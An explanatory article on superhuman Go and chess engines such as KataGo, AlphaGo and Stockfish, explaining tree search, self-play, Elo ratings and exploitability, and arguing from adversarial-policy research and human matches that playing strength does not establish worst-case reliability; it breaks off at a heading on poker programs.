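# Superhuman Go and Chess Engines: Verified Strength, Unverified Reliability

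## How Go and chess engines play, and what strength and reliability mean

Go and chess engines are computer programs that play those games. The best are superhuman, meaning that in ordinary play they are stronger than the best human players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Superhuman engines for both games are now free to download. The developers of Stockfish, the leading free chess engine, describe it as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware.

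Wu (2019) introduced KataGo, a free Go engine, in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. He developed it at the trading firm Jane Street, and it became the strongest engine available to the public. Amateurs and professionals played against it and used it to analyse their own games. In 2022, after three years of such use, researchers trained a program solely to beat it. The program was a weak Go player, but it steered games into positions that KataGo misjudges, above all those in which KataGo's stones form a closed ring. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), who report the work in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, know of no earlier case in which anyone exploited these weaknesses. KataGo had been superhuman for years, and in that time the games people played against it had not revealed this serious flaw.

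### Capture, life and scoring in Go

Go has two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 grid of lines. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that are adjacent along the lines form a connected group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. Whoever fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones, even if there are forty. The ko rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position, so that the players cannot take and retake the same stone for ever.

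The outcome of most fights depends on whether a group can get two eyes. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that the group encloses. A group with only one eye can still be captured, because the opponent can fill the liberties outside and then play in the eye to take the last liberty. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because no single move can fill both. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group dead if it cannot escape capture, even if its stones stay on the board until the end of the game.

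When two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, they are in a capturing race, and the number of liberties each has decides the outcome. If one has five liberties and the other has four, the group with four is lost whoever moves first. A group that forms a ring around enemy stones, like any other group, needs two eyes or has to win its capturing race.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player gets one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround, and White adds the komi, typically 7.5 points, as compensation for moving second. Before counting, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Engines cannot make such an agreement, so KataGo's training games most often used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board as it stands. Suppose White has walled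 off a corner with one hopeless black stone inside. Two humans would remove the stone and give White the corner. Under plain Tromp-Taylor rules, the empty area there touches both colours, so it counts for neither player until White plays the moves needed to capture the stone. KataGo's version makes an exception only for territory that would stay safe even if its owner passed every turn. Under such rules, a player who passes too early can lose a game that any human opponent would have conceded.

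Players of unequal strength can have a close game if the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with two handicap stones. Son puts this head start at about 18 points in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Shin chose two stones because he thought that humans have no chance in an even game and that three stones would give him the advantage. He lost the first game and won the other two, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), although some analysts had suggested that he might need as many as six stones. Wang and colleagues estimate that a nine-stone handicap would make a human professional practically certain to beat any opponent, human or machine.

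### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The neural network is a function with millions of adjustable numbers. Given a position, one part of it, the policy network, assigns a probability to every legal move, high for moves that are likely to be good. Another part, the value network, estimates the chance that the player to move will win. In KataGo the two share most of their computation, so engineers call them the policy head and value head of one network.

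An engine could stop there and play the most probable move. Tree search improves on that by looking ahead. It grows a tree of positions, with the current position at the root, and adds one position at a time. Each addition begins with a walk down from the root. At every position on the way, the walk takes the move *c* with the highest score on this formula, which KataGo inherited with small changes from DeepMind's engines:

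$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N(c)}$$

*V(c)* is the average of the value estimates the search has collected beyond the move *c*, from the point of view of the player choosing. *P(c)* is the policy network's probability for *c*. *N(c)* is the number of earlier walks through *c*, and *N*<sub>total</sub> is the number through all the alternatives together. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the averages of all the moves that led there.

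In an invented example, after 100 walks, move A has an average value of 0.55, a policy probability of 0.6 and 80 walks, so it scores about 0.63. Move B has an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.1 and 5 walks, and it scores about 0.68. The next walk goes to B because it has had so few. A move can also start with a very low policy probability, such as 0.001. The search scores an untried move as up to 0.2 worse than the current position, and with the constants in Wu's paper it would need about 30,000 walks before it tried that move once.

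So the search corrects the policy network, but slowly where the policy network is badly wrong. If the value network misjudges a whole family of positions in the same direction, averaging over more of them doesn't help until the walks go deep enough to reach the capture of the stones.

After a set number of walks, KataGo essentially plays the move that most of them went through. The number of positions the search evaluates for one move is called the number of visits, and more visits mean stronger play. Wang and colleagues estimate that the best KataGo network of 2022 plays like a weak professional with no search and is superhuman beyond about 128 visits. With 512 visits, they put it more than 600 points above the best human on the Elo scale, a measure of strength fitted to game results. The estimates are rough because they link games between several engines and assume that ratings carry over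 from one to the next, but the margin is wide enough to allow for considerable error. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

### How KataGo learns

The numbers inside the network come from self-play, meaning games KataGo plays against copies of itself. It started with random moves and had no human games to learn from. Training adjusts the policy network to predict the moves that the search favoured, and the value network to predict the results of the games. Since the search plays better than the policy network alone, the policy network improves by imitating it. A better policy network then improves the next search, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

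Wu's own contribution was to reduce the computation this takes. The result of a game, win or loss, gives little evidence about where on the board play went wrong. He therefore had the network also predict the final owner of every intersection, so that misjudging a corner produced an error signal in that corner. He also ran the full search on only a quarter of the turns and a quick one on the rest, which gave more finished games for the same computation. The original run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. The resulting engine overtook ELF OpenGo, a superhuman engine from Facebook, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

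Volunteers have continued KataGo's training since November 2020, and by autumn 2026 the project had recorded more than 106 million further training games. In March 2022, the project replaced the engine's plain tree search with a graph search, in which different move orders that lead to the same position can share one entry. In August 2026, it began moving its self-play to transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models.

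All of this experience comes from positions reached in games between copies of KataGo. To widen the range, KataGo mixes random noise into the policy probabilities at the root during training, with a weight of one quarter, so that games sometimes include moves it would otherwise have neglected. Self-play also removes weaknesses that are easy to find, because some copy will exploit them and win, and later training will teach KataGo the correct response. Wang and colleagues therefore expected any remaining weaknesses to be hard to find. This process does not correct mistakes in shapes that strong self-play almost never produces.

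### Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish

In chess, each side starts with sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares and tries to checkmate the enemy king by attacking it so that it cannot escape. Draws are common in chess, but the half point in the komi rules them out in Go. Captures can leave only a few pieces on a chessboard, while a Go board tends to fill up. Counting the pieces gives a usable first judgement of many chess positions, but Go has no comparable method.

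Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is a chess engine with the same general design as KataGo, including a policy network, a value network, tree search and self-play. It is different from the similarly named Leela Zero, a Go engine that was one of those Wu used to measure KataGo's progress.

Stockfish has a much smaller and faster network, and it makes up for the cruder evaluation by examining far more positions. It uses alpha-beta search, which goes through the moves, the replies, the answers to those replies and so on to some depth, assuming that each side picks its best move. To save work, it drops a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18, released in 2026, searches more than 500 million positions a second. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* gives a figure for KataGo of 26,000 variations in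 20 seconds, or 1,300 a second. The ratio of several hundred thousand to one is only a rough guide, because the games and hardware differ and a variation may not be the same thing as a position.

In chess, evaluation that takes little compute has done very well. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) describes alpha-beta search with a simple network as the state of the art, able to beat Lc0 and to run on a home computer. Stockfish and Lc0 are less independent than their designs suggest, because the Stockfish developers train their network on Lc0's evaluations of more than 100 billion positions.

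### Strength and reliability

An engine's strength is how often it wins against ordinary opponents, who are trying to play well. Its reliability is how rarely it makes a serious error across all the positions an opponent can bring about, including unusual ones. "Superhuman" refers only to strength. Wang and colleagues make much the same distinction between average-case and worst-case performance.

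Suppose an engine loses every game in which one rare shape appears and wins all the others. If the shape appears by chance in one ordinary game in 1,000, the engine wins the other 999 and is very strong by any normal standard. Fixing the flaw completely would raise its win rate by only 0.1 percentage points. But an opponent who learns about the shape and finds a way to steer every game towards it will beat the same, unchanged engine every time.

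Ordinary games would give little warning. In about nine out of ten 100-game tests, the engine would win every game. A loss would look like any other unless somebody studied the game and recognised the cause.

The flaw in this example matters because an opponent can steer the game toward the shape. If the shape could arise only after moves that the engine never plays, the flaw would be harmless, however badly the engine misevaluated the position. Reliability therefore concerns the positions that an opponent can bring about, not every possible arrangement of stones.

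Chess engines have had similar weaknesses. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played an online game against Rybka, one of the strongest engines of its day, and reached a position so locked up that hardly anything could move. Klein recounts that Rybka avoided a draw by repetition because it had the more valuable pieces, then made a bad move after more than 170 moves and lost. Rybka had counted the pieces correctly, but its material advantage did not matter in that position, and the danger was too many moves ahead for its search to find. Closed positions remain a known difficulty. The Stockfish developers list better evaluation of fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, among the improvements of 2026.

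In his two wins against KataGo, Shin began about 18 points ahead and kept enough of that lead by playing good Go. Even with that head start, he was unsure that he could win consistently, according to The Korea Times. His wins help measure how much stronger KataGo is than the best human, but they are not evidence that he found a kind of position that KataGo evaluates incorrectly.

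## Match results: how playing strength is confirmed

Playing strength is unusually easy to check because the rules determine who won. A short program can count the points in Go or recognise checkmate in chess. Two engines can finish a game in minutes or less, and one computer can run many games at once. Wang and colleagues played 3,200 games to measure the gap between two versions of KataGo.

Confirming who won a game also doesn't require understanding the moves, whereas marking a translation requires knowing both languages. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) kept a running record of the match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol for DeepMind, the company he heads. In the fifth game, AlphaGo played an early move that was either a mistake or a creative new idea, and the commentators went back and forth about who was ahead. AlphaGo won after 280 moves, but the win didn't settle whether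 the early move was a mistake.

### From win rates to Elo ratings

The Elo system turns win rates into a scale. If players A and B have the ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Turned round, the formula gives the rating difference that corresponds to a win rate *p*:

$$R_A - R_B = 400 \cdot \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

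Suppose a new engine wins 60 of 100 games against an old one. Then *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, its logarithm is 0.176, and the new engine is estimated to be 70 points stronger. Luck can greatly affect the result of 100 games, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 145 points. With 600 wins in 1,000 games, the estimate is still 70 points, but the interval shrinks to about 50 to 90.

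Rating differences also add up. If A is rated 200 points above B and B is rated 200 above C, the formula predicts that A will beat C ten times for every loss, even if the two have never met. This is useful for comparing engines with humans, because engines and humans rarely play each other. It works only if wins are transitive, meaning that a player who beats B also beats the players B beats.

### How Stockfish's developers test a change

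Stockfish's developers routinely use matches to test proposed changes to the program. A system called Fishtest runs games between the changed version and the current one on volunteers' computers. The two versions play each opening twice, with colours reversed, so that neither benefits from an opening that favours one side.

Most useful changes add only a few Elo points. A gain of two points raises the expected score from 50% to 50.29%, and detecting such a small difference takes an enormous number of games. Fixing that number in advance would waste computing time, because some bad changes can be identified early. The developers therefore use a sequential probability ratio test, which checks the results as they come in and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

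The test compares two hypotheses, for example that a change adds nothing and that it adds two points. It calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be if the change added two points than if it added nothing. The change passes if this ratio reaches 19 and fails if it falls to 1/19. Until then, the games continue. The number 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05, and these thresholds limit the risks of accepting a change that adds nothing and of rejecting a real two-point gain to about 5% each.

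In a simplified version without draws, every win multiplies the ratio by 1.0058 and every loss multiplies it by 0.9942. The changed version needs over 500 more wins than losses to pass, and the lead it needs grows as the test goes on because a win and a loss together lower the ratio very slightly. The real calculation includes draws and treats the two games from each opening as a pair. Tests often take tens of thousands of games. A change that passes in fast games normally has to pass again in slower ones, but nobody has to explain why it helps.

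### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

Humans can't play tens of thousands of games, so the evidence of how strong engines are against them comes from short matches. AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five even games in March 2016 under Chinese rules, with a komi of 7.5. Each side had two hours plus three 60-second overtime periods. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

AlphaGo's score of four out of five against Lee corresponds to a lead of 240 Elo points. But if the two had been equal, AlphaGo would have won at least four games in 19% of such matches. The 95% interval runs from about 160 points weaker than Lee to about 900 points stronger. By itself, the match showed little more than that AlphaGo belonged among the best players in the world.

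The fourth game is the most interesting for reliability. Michael Redmond, an American professional who commented on the match, told Garlock that Lee had been trying one strategy since game 2, which was to take territory first and then invade AlphaGo's large open areas at the last minute. It had failed until game 4, when Lee invaded the middle of the board with move 78. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000. 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo* reproduces tweets in which Hassabis said that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake the program did not detect until around move 87. AlphaGo therefore misjudged its worsening position for about eight moves. It resigned after move 180.

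On the evening of game 5, a speaker at the University of Alberta (2016) asked whether game 4 had been a fluke or whether Lee had worked out how to beat AlphaGo. AlphaGo won that night, but the win did not show which was true. One commentator quoted by Hassabis thought AlphaGo's move 48 in game 5 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4, though this time the move did not lose AlphaGo the game.

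The loss surprised AlphaGo's developers less than it surprised the public. Hsu (2020) summarises an interview in which David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, described "holes" in its play that showed up in roughly one game in five. Silver had predicted before the match that AlphaGo might lose a game this way. At that rate, a five-game match has a 67% chance of containing at least one such game. The one-in-five figure deserves some caution because it fits the 4–1 score conveniently and comes from a summary of an interview years later. If the figure is right, the developers already knew of a weakness that three straight wins against Lee had not revealed.

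Right after game 4, Hassabis told reporters that Lee's play had pressured AlphaGo into mistakes and that the team had come to Korea to test AlphaGo's limits, beSUCCESS reported. By June 2016 the team had fixed the weakness from that game, according to a talk by DeepMind researcher Aja Huang described on O'Reilly's website. The more ambitious response was AlphaZero, a successor that learned from self-play without human games. Hsu reports that its developers built it partly to eliminate AlphaGo's weaknesses.

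Silver called these errors "delusions", which an interviewer for Communications of the ACM explains as persistent holes in AlphaGo's evaluation. Silver attributed them partly to the human games in the training data and partly to the search, and his remedy was more self-play. As with KataGo, self-play corrects only errors in positions that it reaches.

### ELF OpenGo and the number of visits that beats a human

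The Facebook engine ELF OpenGo, which KataGo later overtook, has a much better record against humans. It won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked third, fifth, 23rd and 30th in the world. Five of those games were against Shin Jin-seo, who later rose to first place. An engine only as strong as its opponents would win all 20 games about once in a million attempts.

ELF OpenGo won 20 of 20 games. Wang and colleagues calculate from this, with 95% confidence, that its true win rate against such players was at least 83%, a lead of at least 277 Elo points. It could therefore still have a loss rate of one game in six.

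Wang and colleagues estimate how much search KataGo needs to surpass top professionals. They link ELF OpenGo's games against humans to games between engines, because no one has played enough games between top professionals and KataGo at various search settings to measure this directly. Their ratings use the scale of goratings.org, a site that ranks professionals, where the best human was rated 3,845 in 2022.

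| Player | How its rating follows | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, early version, 80,000 visits | 400 points above the best human, by assumption | 4,245 |
| ELF OpenGo, final version, 80,000 visits | 150 points stronger than the early version | 4,395 |
| KataGo's 2019 network, 80,000 visits | At least equal to ELF OpenGo's final version | 4,395 |
| KataGo's 2019 network, 1,600 visits | 834 points weaker with less search | 3,561 |
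| KataGo's 2022 network, no search | 823 points weaker, from 27 wins in 3,200 games | 2,738 |
| KataGo's 2022 network, 8 visits | 325 points stronger than with no search | 3,063 |
| KataGo's 2022 network, 512 visits | 1,762 points stronger than with no search | 4,500 |

The first figure, a lead of 400 points, is the least certain. It means beating the best human in about ten games out of eleven, and a 20–0 record against mostly lower-ranked players doesn't quite establish that, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

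KataGo would need few visits to match the best human even if ELF OpenGo's assumed rating were too high. Between 8 and 512 visits, each doubling adds about 240 points, so a straight line between the two ratings passes the best human at around 80 visits. Wang and colleagues' threshold of 128 visits leaves a small margin. If the assumption was 400 points too generous and ELF OpenGo was only as good as the best human, the crossing point would move to about 250 visits, which KataGo still reaches in a fraction of a second on good hardware.

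Wang and colleagues also checked the bottom of this ladder without relying on ELF OpenGo. On the online Go server KGS, a slightly weaker KataGo network playing without search ranked among people who were in the European top 100. They warn that online players concentrate less than in tournaments and sometimes cheat by using an engine. Over repeated games, players there can also adjust to a bot, which never adjusts to them.

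Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) made the same kind of estimate for newer networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The highest human rating ever was 3,877. KataGo's networks of December 2023 and May 2024 exceeded it with only 64 visits, at about 3,950 and 3,970. A network that Tseng and colleagues trained themselves, using a transformer in place of KataGo's usual design, was still slightly below the human record at 32,768 visits and reached 3,974 at 65,536.

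That is a thousandfold difference in search for about the same strength, because the networks differ greatly in how well they play before any search. The transformer network had at most about 1,250 days of training on one graphics processor, while KataGo's 2022 network had more than 15,000, so search had to supply more of the transformer network's strength. A smaller difference between networks also explains the gap between 64 and 128 visits. By the straight-line estimate, the 2022 network would be rated about 3,780 at 64 visits, just below the best human, and the newer networks are somewhat stronger. Strength therefore can't be judged from a visit count without knowing the network. All of these estimates also start from the 2,738 in the table, so any error in that figure would affect them all.

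Tseng and colleagues also tested their transformer network against people. It reached ninth place on KGS, and they paid two professionals to play it. It beat Yilun Yang but lost to Ryan Li, who played the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence in the corner that the network misplayed. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which the project corrected by adding positions from the sequence to the training by hand. Tseng and colleagues had not included those positions. They asked Li to avoid the Flying Dagger in a second game, and he agreed and lost. The engine was the same in both games, so the choice of opening may well have decided both results.

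### Shin Jin-seo and the two-stone handicap

The best recent evidence is Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 win over KataGo in July 2026. Shin chose to play with two handicap stones because he saw no chance in an even game, and other conditions also favoured him. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*, he had five hours per game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds on a machine with four consumer graphics cards. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Even with these limits, KataGo reportedly searched 26,000 variations per move, which is about 200 times the 128-visit threshold if a variation is roughly a visit.

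Son reports that Shin lost his lead in the first game. KataGo's second move, an unusual approach to his corner, ruined a month of preparation, though Shin thought it might have been a one-point mistake. He resigned after 245 moves, when the broadcast analysis showed him nearly 29 points behind. In the second game, he chose a standard sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board in under six minutes, to leave KataGo less room to catch up. He won that game by 4.5 points, as International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports, and the third by 11.5.

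A handicap match measures a large gap in strength better than even games do, by finding the number of handicap stones at which each side wins half the games. When one side wins nearly every even game, more even games hardly improve the estimate of the gap. By Wang and colleagues' ratings, the best human of 2022 would win about one even game in 44 against KataGo with 512 visits, and fewer if KataGo used more visits.

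For Shin and KataGo, three games put that number very roughly at two stones. A player with a one-in-four chance in each game would win at least two out of three about 16% of the time. Other evidence suggests that Shin would do worse in a longer series. He had never beaten an AI of similar strength when practicing with two stones, according to International Business Times Australia. KataGo had also dominated other professionals at two stones and beaten some at three or four, as Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* reports.

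A handicap result is also an imperfect measure of the gap in even games, because the two call for different skills. A player with a large lead can win by keeping the game quiet, while the player behind has to create complications. KataGo isn't built to create them, because its search models the opponent's replies with its own policy network and so gives little weight to traps that only a weaker player would fall into. Shin told The Korea Times that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. He also told Kyunghyang Shinmun that guarding a lead would hardly win him an even game, and that he would have to return to his usual fighting style to create chances.

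### Which opponents and positions a match samples

Lee, Li and Shin were all trying to play well. They looked for weak points, and Li found a real one, but they looked among moves that a professional regards as playable. A top player with only three or five games and a lot of prize money at stake has little reason to try a strategy that looks absurd. The program that beat KataGo in 2022 won with a strategy that loses to amateurs. KataGo's games against good players would have contained very little of that kind of play, however many of them it had beaten.

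Engines can play each other often enough to provide a large sample of games, but their opponents are less varied. Fishtest pits Stockfish against slightly different versions of itself. Wang and colleagues used games among KataGo's own networks to work out how much search adds to its rating. If both players misjudge the same kind of position, neither has any reason to steer towards it, and if it comes up by chance, the player who could profit may not see how. Millions of such games can therefore measure very precisely how much better one version is than another without exposing an error that both share.

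Even an error that only the new version makes can be too rare to show up in its rating. A flaw that comes up in one game in 1,000, like the rare shape in the earlier example, would lower a new Stockfish's rating by about a third of an Elo point relative to an otherwise equal version. Detecting a difference that small takes about 33 times as many games as detecting a two-point difference.

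## Game theory: why win rates do not measure the worst case

An engine's reliability depends on how it does against the opponent best able to beat it, and a match may not include that opponent. Game theorists use exploitability to measure how badly the engine would do against such an opponent. Nobody can calculate exploitability for Go, but its definition shows why win rates against other opponents don't measure the worst case.

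### Best response, minimax value and exploitability

In game theory, a strategy specifies a player's move, or the probability of each move, in every position that can arise. An engine with fixed settings is therefore a strategy. Every fixed strategy *σ* has a best response, which is an opposing strategy that gets the best possible average result against *σ*. A best response to *σ* may lose to every other opponent.

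Some games favour one side, so an opponent can gain something even against perfect play. The minimax value *v* is the average result the opponent gets when both sides play perfectly. Exploitability is whatever the best response gets beyond that:

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \max_{\tau} u(\tau, \sigma) - v$$

Here *u*(*τ*, *σ*) is the average result of opponent *τ* against *σ*. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses this definition for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the exploitability is zero, no opponent, even one who knows *σ* in full, can do better against *σ* than against a perfect player.

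In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, *v* is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every time, which wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and gains 0.25 points per round on average. The player's exploitability is therefore 0.25. But against opponents who choose each move with equal probability, the player breaks even on average, as a perfect player would, so no number of rounds against them would reveal the flaw in its results.

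In Go, suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and each side plays Black in half the games. There are no draws, so perfect play wins for one of the colours, which makes *v* 0.5 and puts exploitability between 0 and 0.5. An engine that always plays the same move in the same position has an exploitability of either 0 or 0.5. It is 0.5 if the engine ever throws away a won game in a position that an opponent can reach, because an opponent playing the best response reaches that position every time and wins every game.

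KataGo's moves vary a little, but Wang and colleagues assumed it still had weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. They wanted to know how hard those weak spots were to find, so they measured the computing power needed to train their adversary, the program they built to beat one fixed engine, as well as the adversary's win rate. If they had measured only the win rate, training KataGo for longer would have counted as a successful attack on the older version.

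### Why a successful adversary gives only a lower bound

Calculating exploitability exactly means searching the whole game tree for the best response, which is feasible only in small games. Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions. Knowing in advance how KataGo will reply makes the search smaller, but it is still too large to complete because the opponent can choose any legal move on every turn. With 200 choices a turn, the opponent's first 20 moves alone allow about 10<sup>46</sup> lines of play.

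Any actual opponent's win rate, however, gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best response by definition does at least as well as that opponent. Wang and colleagues' adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.47 out of a possible 0.5, with a sampling error of about 0.01. The bound holds regardless of how the adversary found its moves or whether it can play Go well.

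A low win rate for the adversary is much harder to interpret, because the engine may be robust or the attack may be poor. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) used search and reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, to approximate a best response. In small games, its estimates converged to the known answer. It also attacked a copy of AlphaZero and, according to Wang and colleagues, won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The 65% win rate gives a lower bound of 0.15 on exploitability, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero is more robust than KataGo, because a longer or better-designed attack might have won far more often.

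### A 620-point lead and a defeat by novices

By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of 400 · log<sub>10</sub>(0.973/0.027), or about 620 points. KataGo's estimated rating was 4,500 with 512 visits, and it is stronger with 4,096. If ratings were transitive, the adversary would be rated above 5,100, and the best human of 2022 would win about one game in 1,500 against it.

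A member of Wang and colleagues' team who is a novice at Go beat the adversary with both colours, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play it on the server KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, which is a novice's rank. The comparison was slightly unfair to the adversary, because it chose its moves as if its opponent were KataGo. The team doubts that an accurate model of human play would have helped it much, because it also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

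No set of ratings can fit these results, because the adversary would need a higher rating than KataGo, KataGo a higher one than the novice, and the novice a higher one than the adversary. Rock-paper-scissors has the same kind of cycle.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proved that any table of results between players splits into a transitive part, which ratings can describe, and a cyclic part, in which every player's gains and losses cancel out. The table below shows this split for three players. Only the 620 lead was measured, and the other two are invented for illustration.

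| Pairing | Lead in Elo points | Lead according to the best-fitting ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary over KataGo | 620 | −580 | 1,200 |
| KataGo over novice | 2,800 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Novice over adversary | 180 | −1,020 | 1,200 |

The best-fitting ratings put the adversary 580 points below KataGo, which implies that it should win about 3% of their games, but it wins 97%. Although the ratings fairly summarize how the three players do on average, they are badly wrong about the one pairing that matters for reliability.

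Some researchers rank programs without assuming transitivity. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses two ranking methods that allow for cycles. Such methods still describe only the programs entered in the comparison, so KataGo would rank first if no adversary were among them.

### What a record without failures proves

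Suppose an engine plays *n* games without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p* per game, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, then, 300 clean games put the failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%.

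The failure rate *p* depends on both the engine and its opponents, so the bound covers future games only if the opponents come from the same population as those in the test. For example, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. After they added a rule to prevent this, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. By the formula, KataGo's failure rate against that opponent was below 0.3%. They then trained a second adversary, which won all 1,048 of its games against the same protected engine playing without search.

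More games of the same kind would have narrowed the 0.3% without bringing the second result any closer. Testing against varied opponents doesn't guarantee a warning either. If one player in 100,000 on a server used a winning trick, a test of 3,000 games against randomly chosen players would have a 3% chance of including such a player.

### Why researchers expected self-play to remove weaknesses

Self-play removes weaknesses that copies of the engine can find in each other, and idealised versions of the process have been proven to leave none. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium in games like Go, where nothing is hidden and one side's gain is the other's loss. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so in these games neither strategy is exploitable.

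Training can find the right move in positions one move from the end of the game by trying every move. It can then use those answers to solve positions two moves from the end, and so on back to the empty board. This works if training visits every position, tries every move there, and stores each answer without changing the others.

None of these conditions holds for KataGo. Wang and colleagues count about 57 million games in the training of its 2022 network. At 250 moves a game, that is about 14 billion positions out of 10<sup>172</sup>. In each training position, the search mainly explored moves the policy network already favoured. KataGo uses one neural network for all positions, so it has to judge nearly every new position by its resemblance to those it was trained on, and no theorem guarantees that it will do this correctly.

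Balduzzi and colleagues point out a further assumption, that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, an engine that always plays rock will learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, even though each version beats the last. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, avoids this cycle by training each version against the average of all earlier versions. Balduzzi and colleagues tried a related approach, which uses a population of opponents, on two games about dividing up limited resources, and it greatly outperformed self-play.

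Go, unlike rock-paper-scissors, has a perfect strategy that nothing beats, so cycles can occur only among imperfect players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that cycles also become rarer as players improve. It represents a game as a spinning top, with height standing for skill and width for the amount of cycling. On this view, games that people enjoy are wide in the middle, where many styles of play beat one another, and narrow at the top, where skill decides nearly everything. An engine that starts high enough, with the help of search and a good network design, should then be able to improve by self-play alone.

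"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies in the middle range of skill, each of which beats the next. In the construction, each player fills one half of the board with stones, in an order that encodes an identification number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a shared table, and the player listed as the loser resigns. People don't play like this, so the proof gives little evidence about cycles among strong players.

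The evidence for the narrow top comes from experiments. Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players per game by varying the depth and the random choices of standard search programs, including some that tried to lose. They found the mixture of players that no other player in the sample could beat on average, removed its members as a group, and repeated this with the rest. A group of one means there is no cycling at that level of skill, while rock, paper and scissors form a group of three. The groups were largest at medium skill, as they had predicted. *JiangJun* (2023) confirmed the same shape for Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

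The Go experiments, however, used 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards. On a 3 by 3 board, a closed ring of stones takes up the entire edge, so an opponent has no room to surround it, and the weakness that Wang and colleagues found in KataGo cannot occur. The sample also contained no player trained to beat one particular opponent. Wang and colleagues see their adversary as evidence against the idea that contests involving an engine as strong as KataGo are mostly transitive. Cycling could still be rare among strong players even though KataGo loses to a weak one, because the theory compares groups of players and allows individual exceptions. For the same reason, the theory gives no assurance about the individual engines people use.

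Czarnecki and colleagues had warned that a learning algorithm trained to beat certain opponents may find a strategy that beats them but is otherwise very weak. They mentioned the exploits that human players had found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. Balduzzi and colleagues had made a similar point about testing. Someone who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that rock is the worse choice, because they haven't seen it beat scissors. Similarly, a program ranked 17 kyu looks worse than every strong player if it is never tested against KataGo, which it can beat.

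### Poker programs and their worst-case opponents

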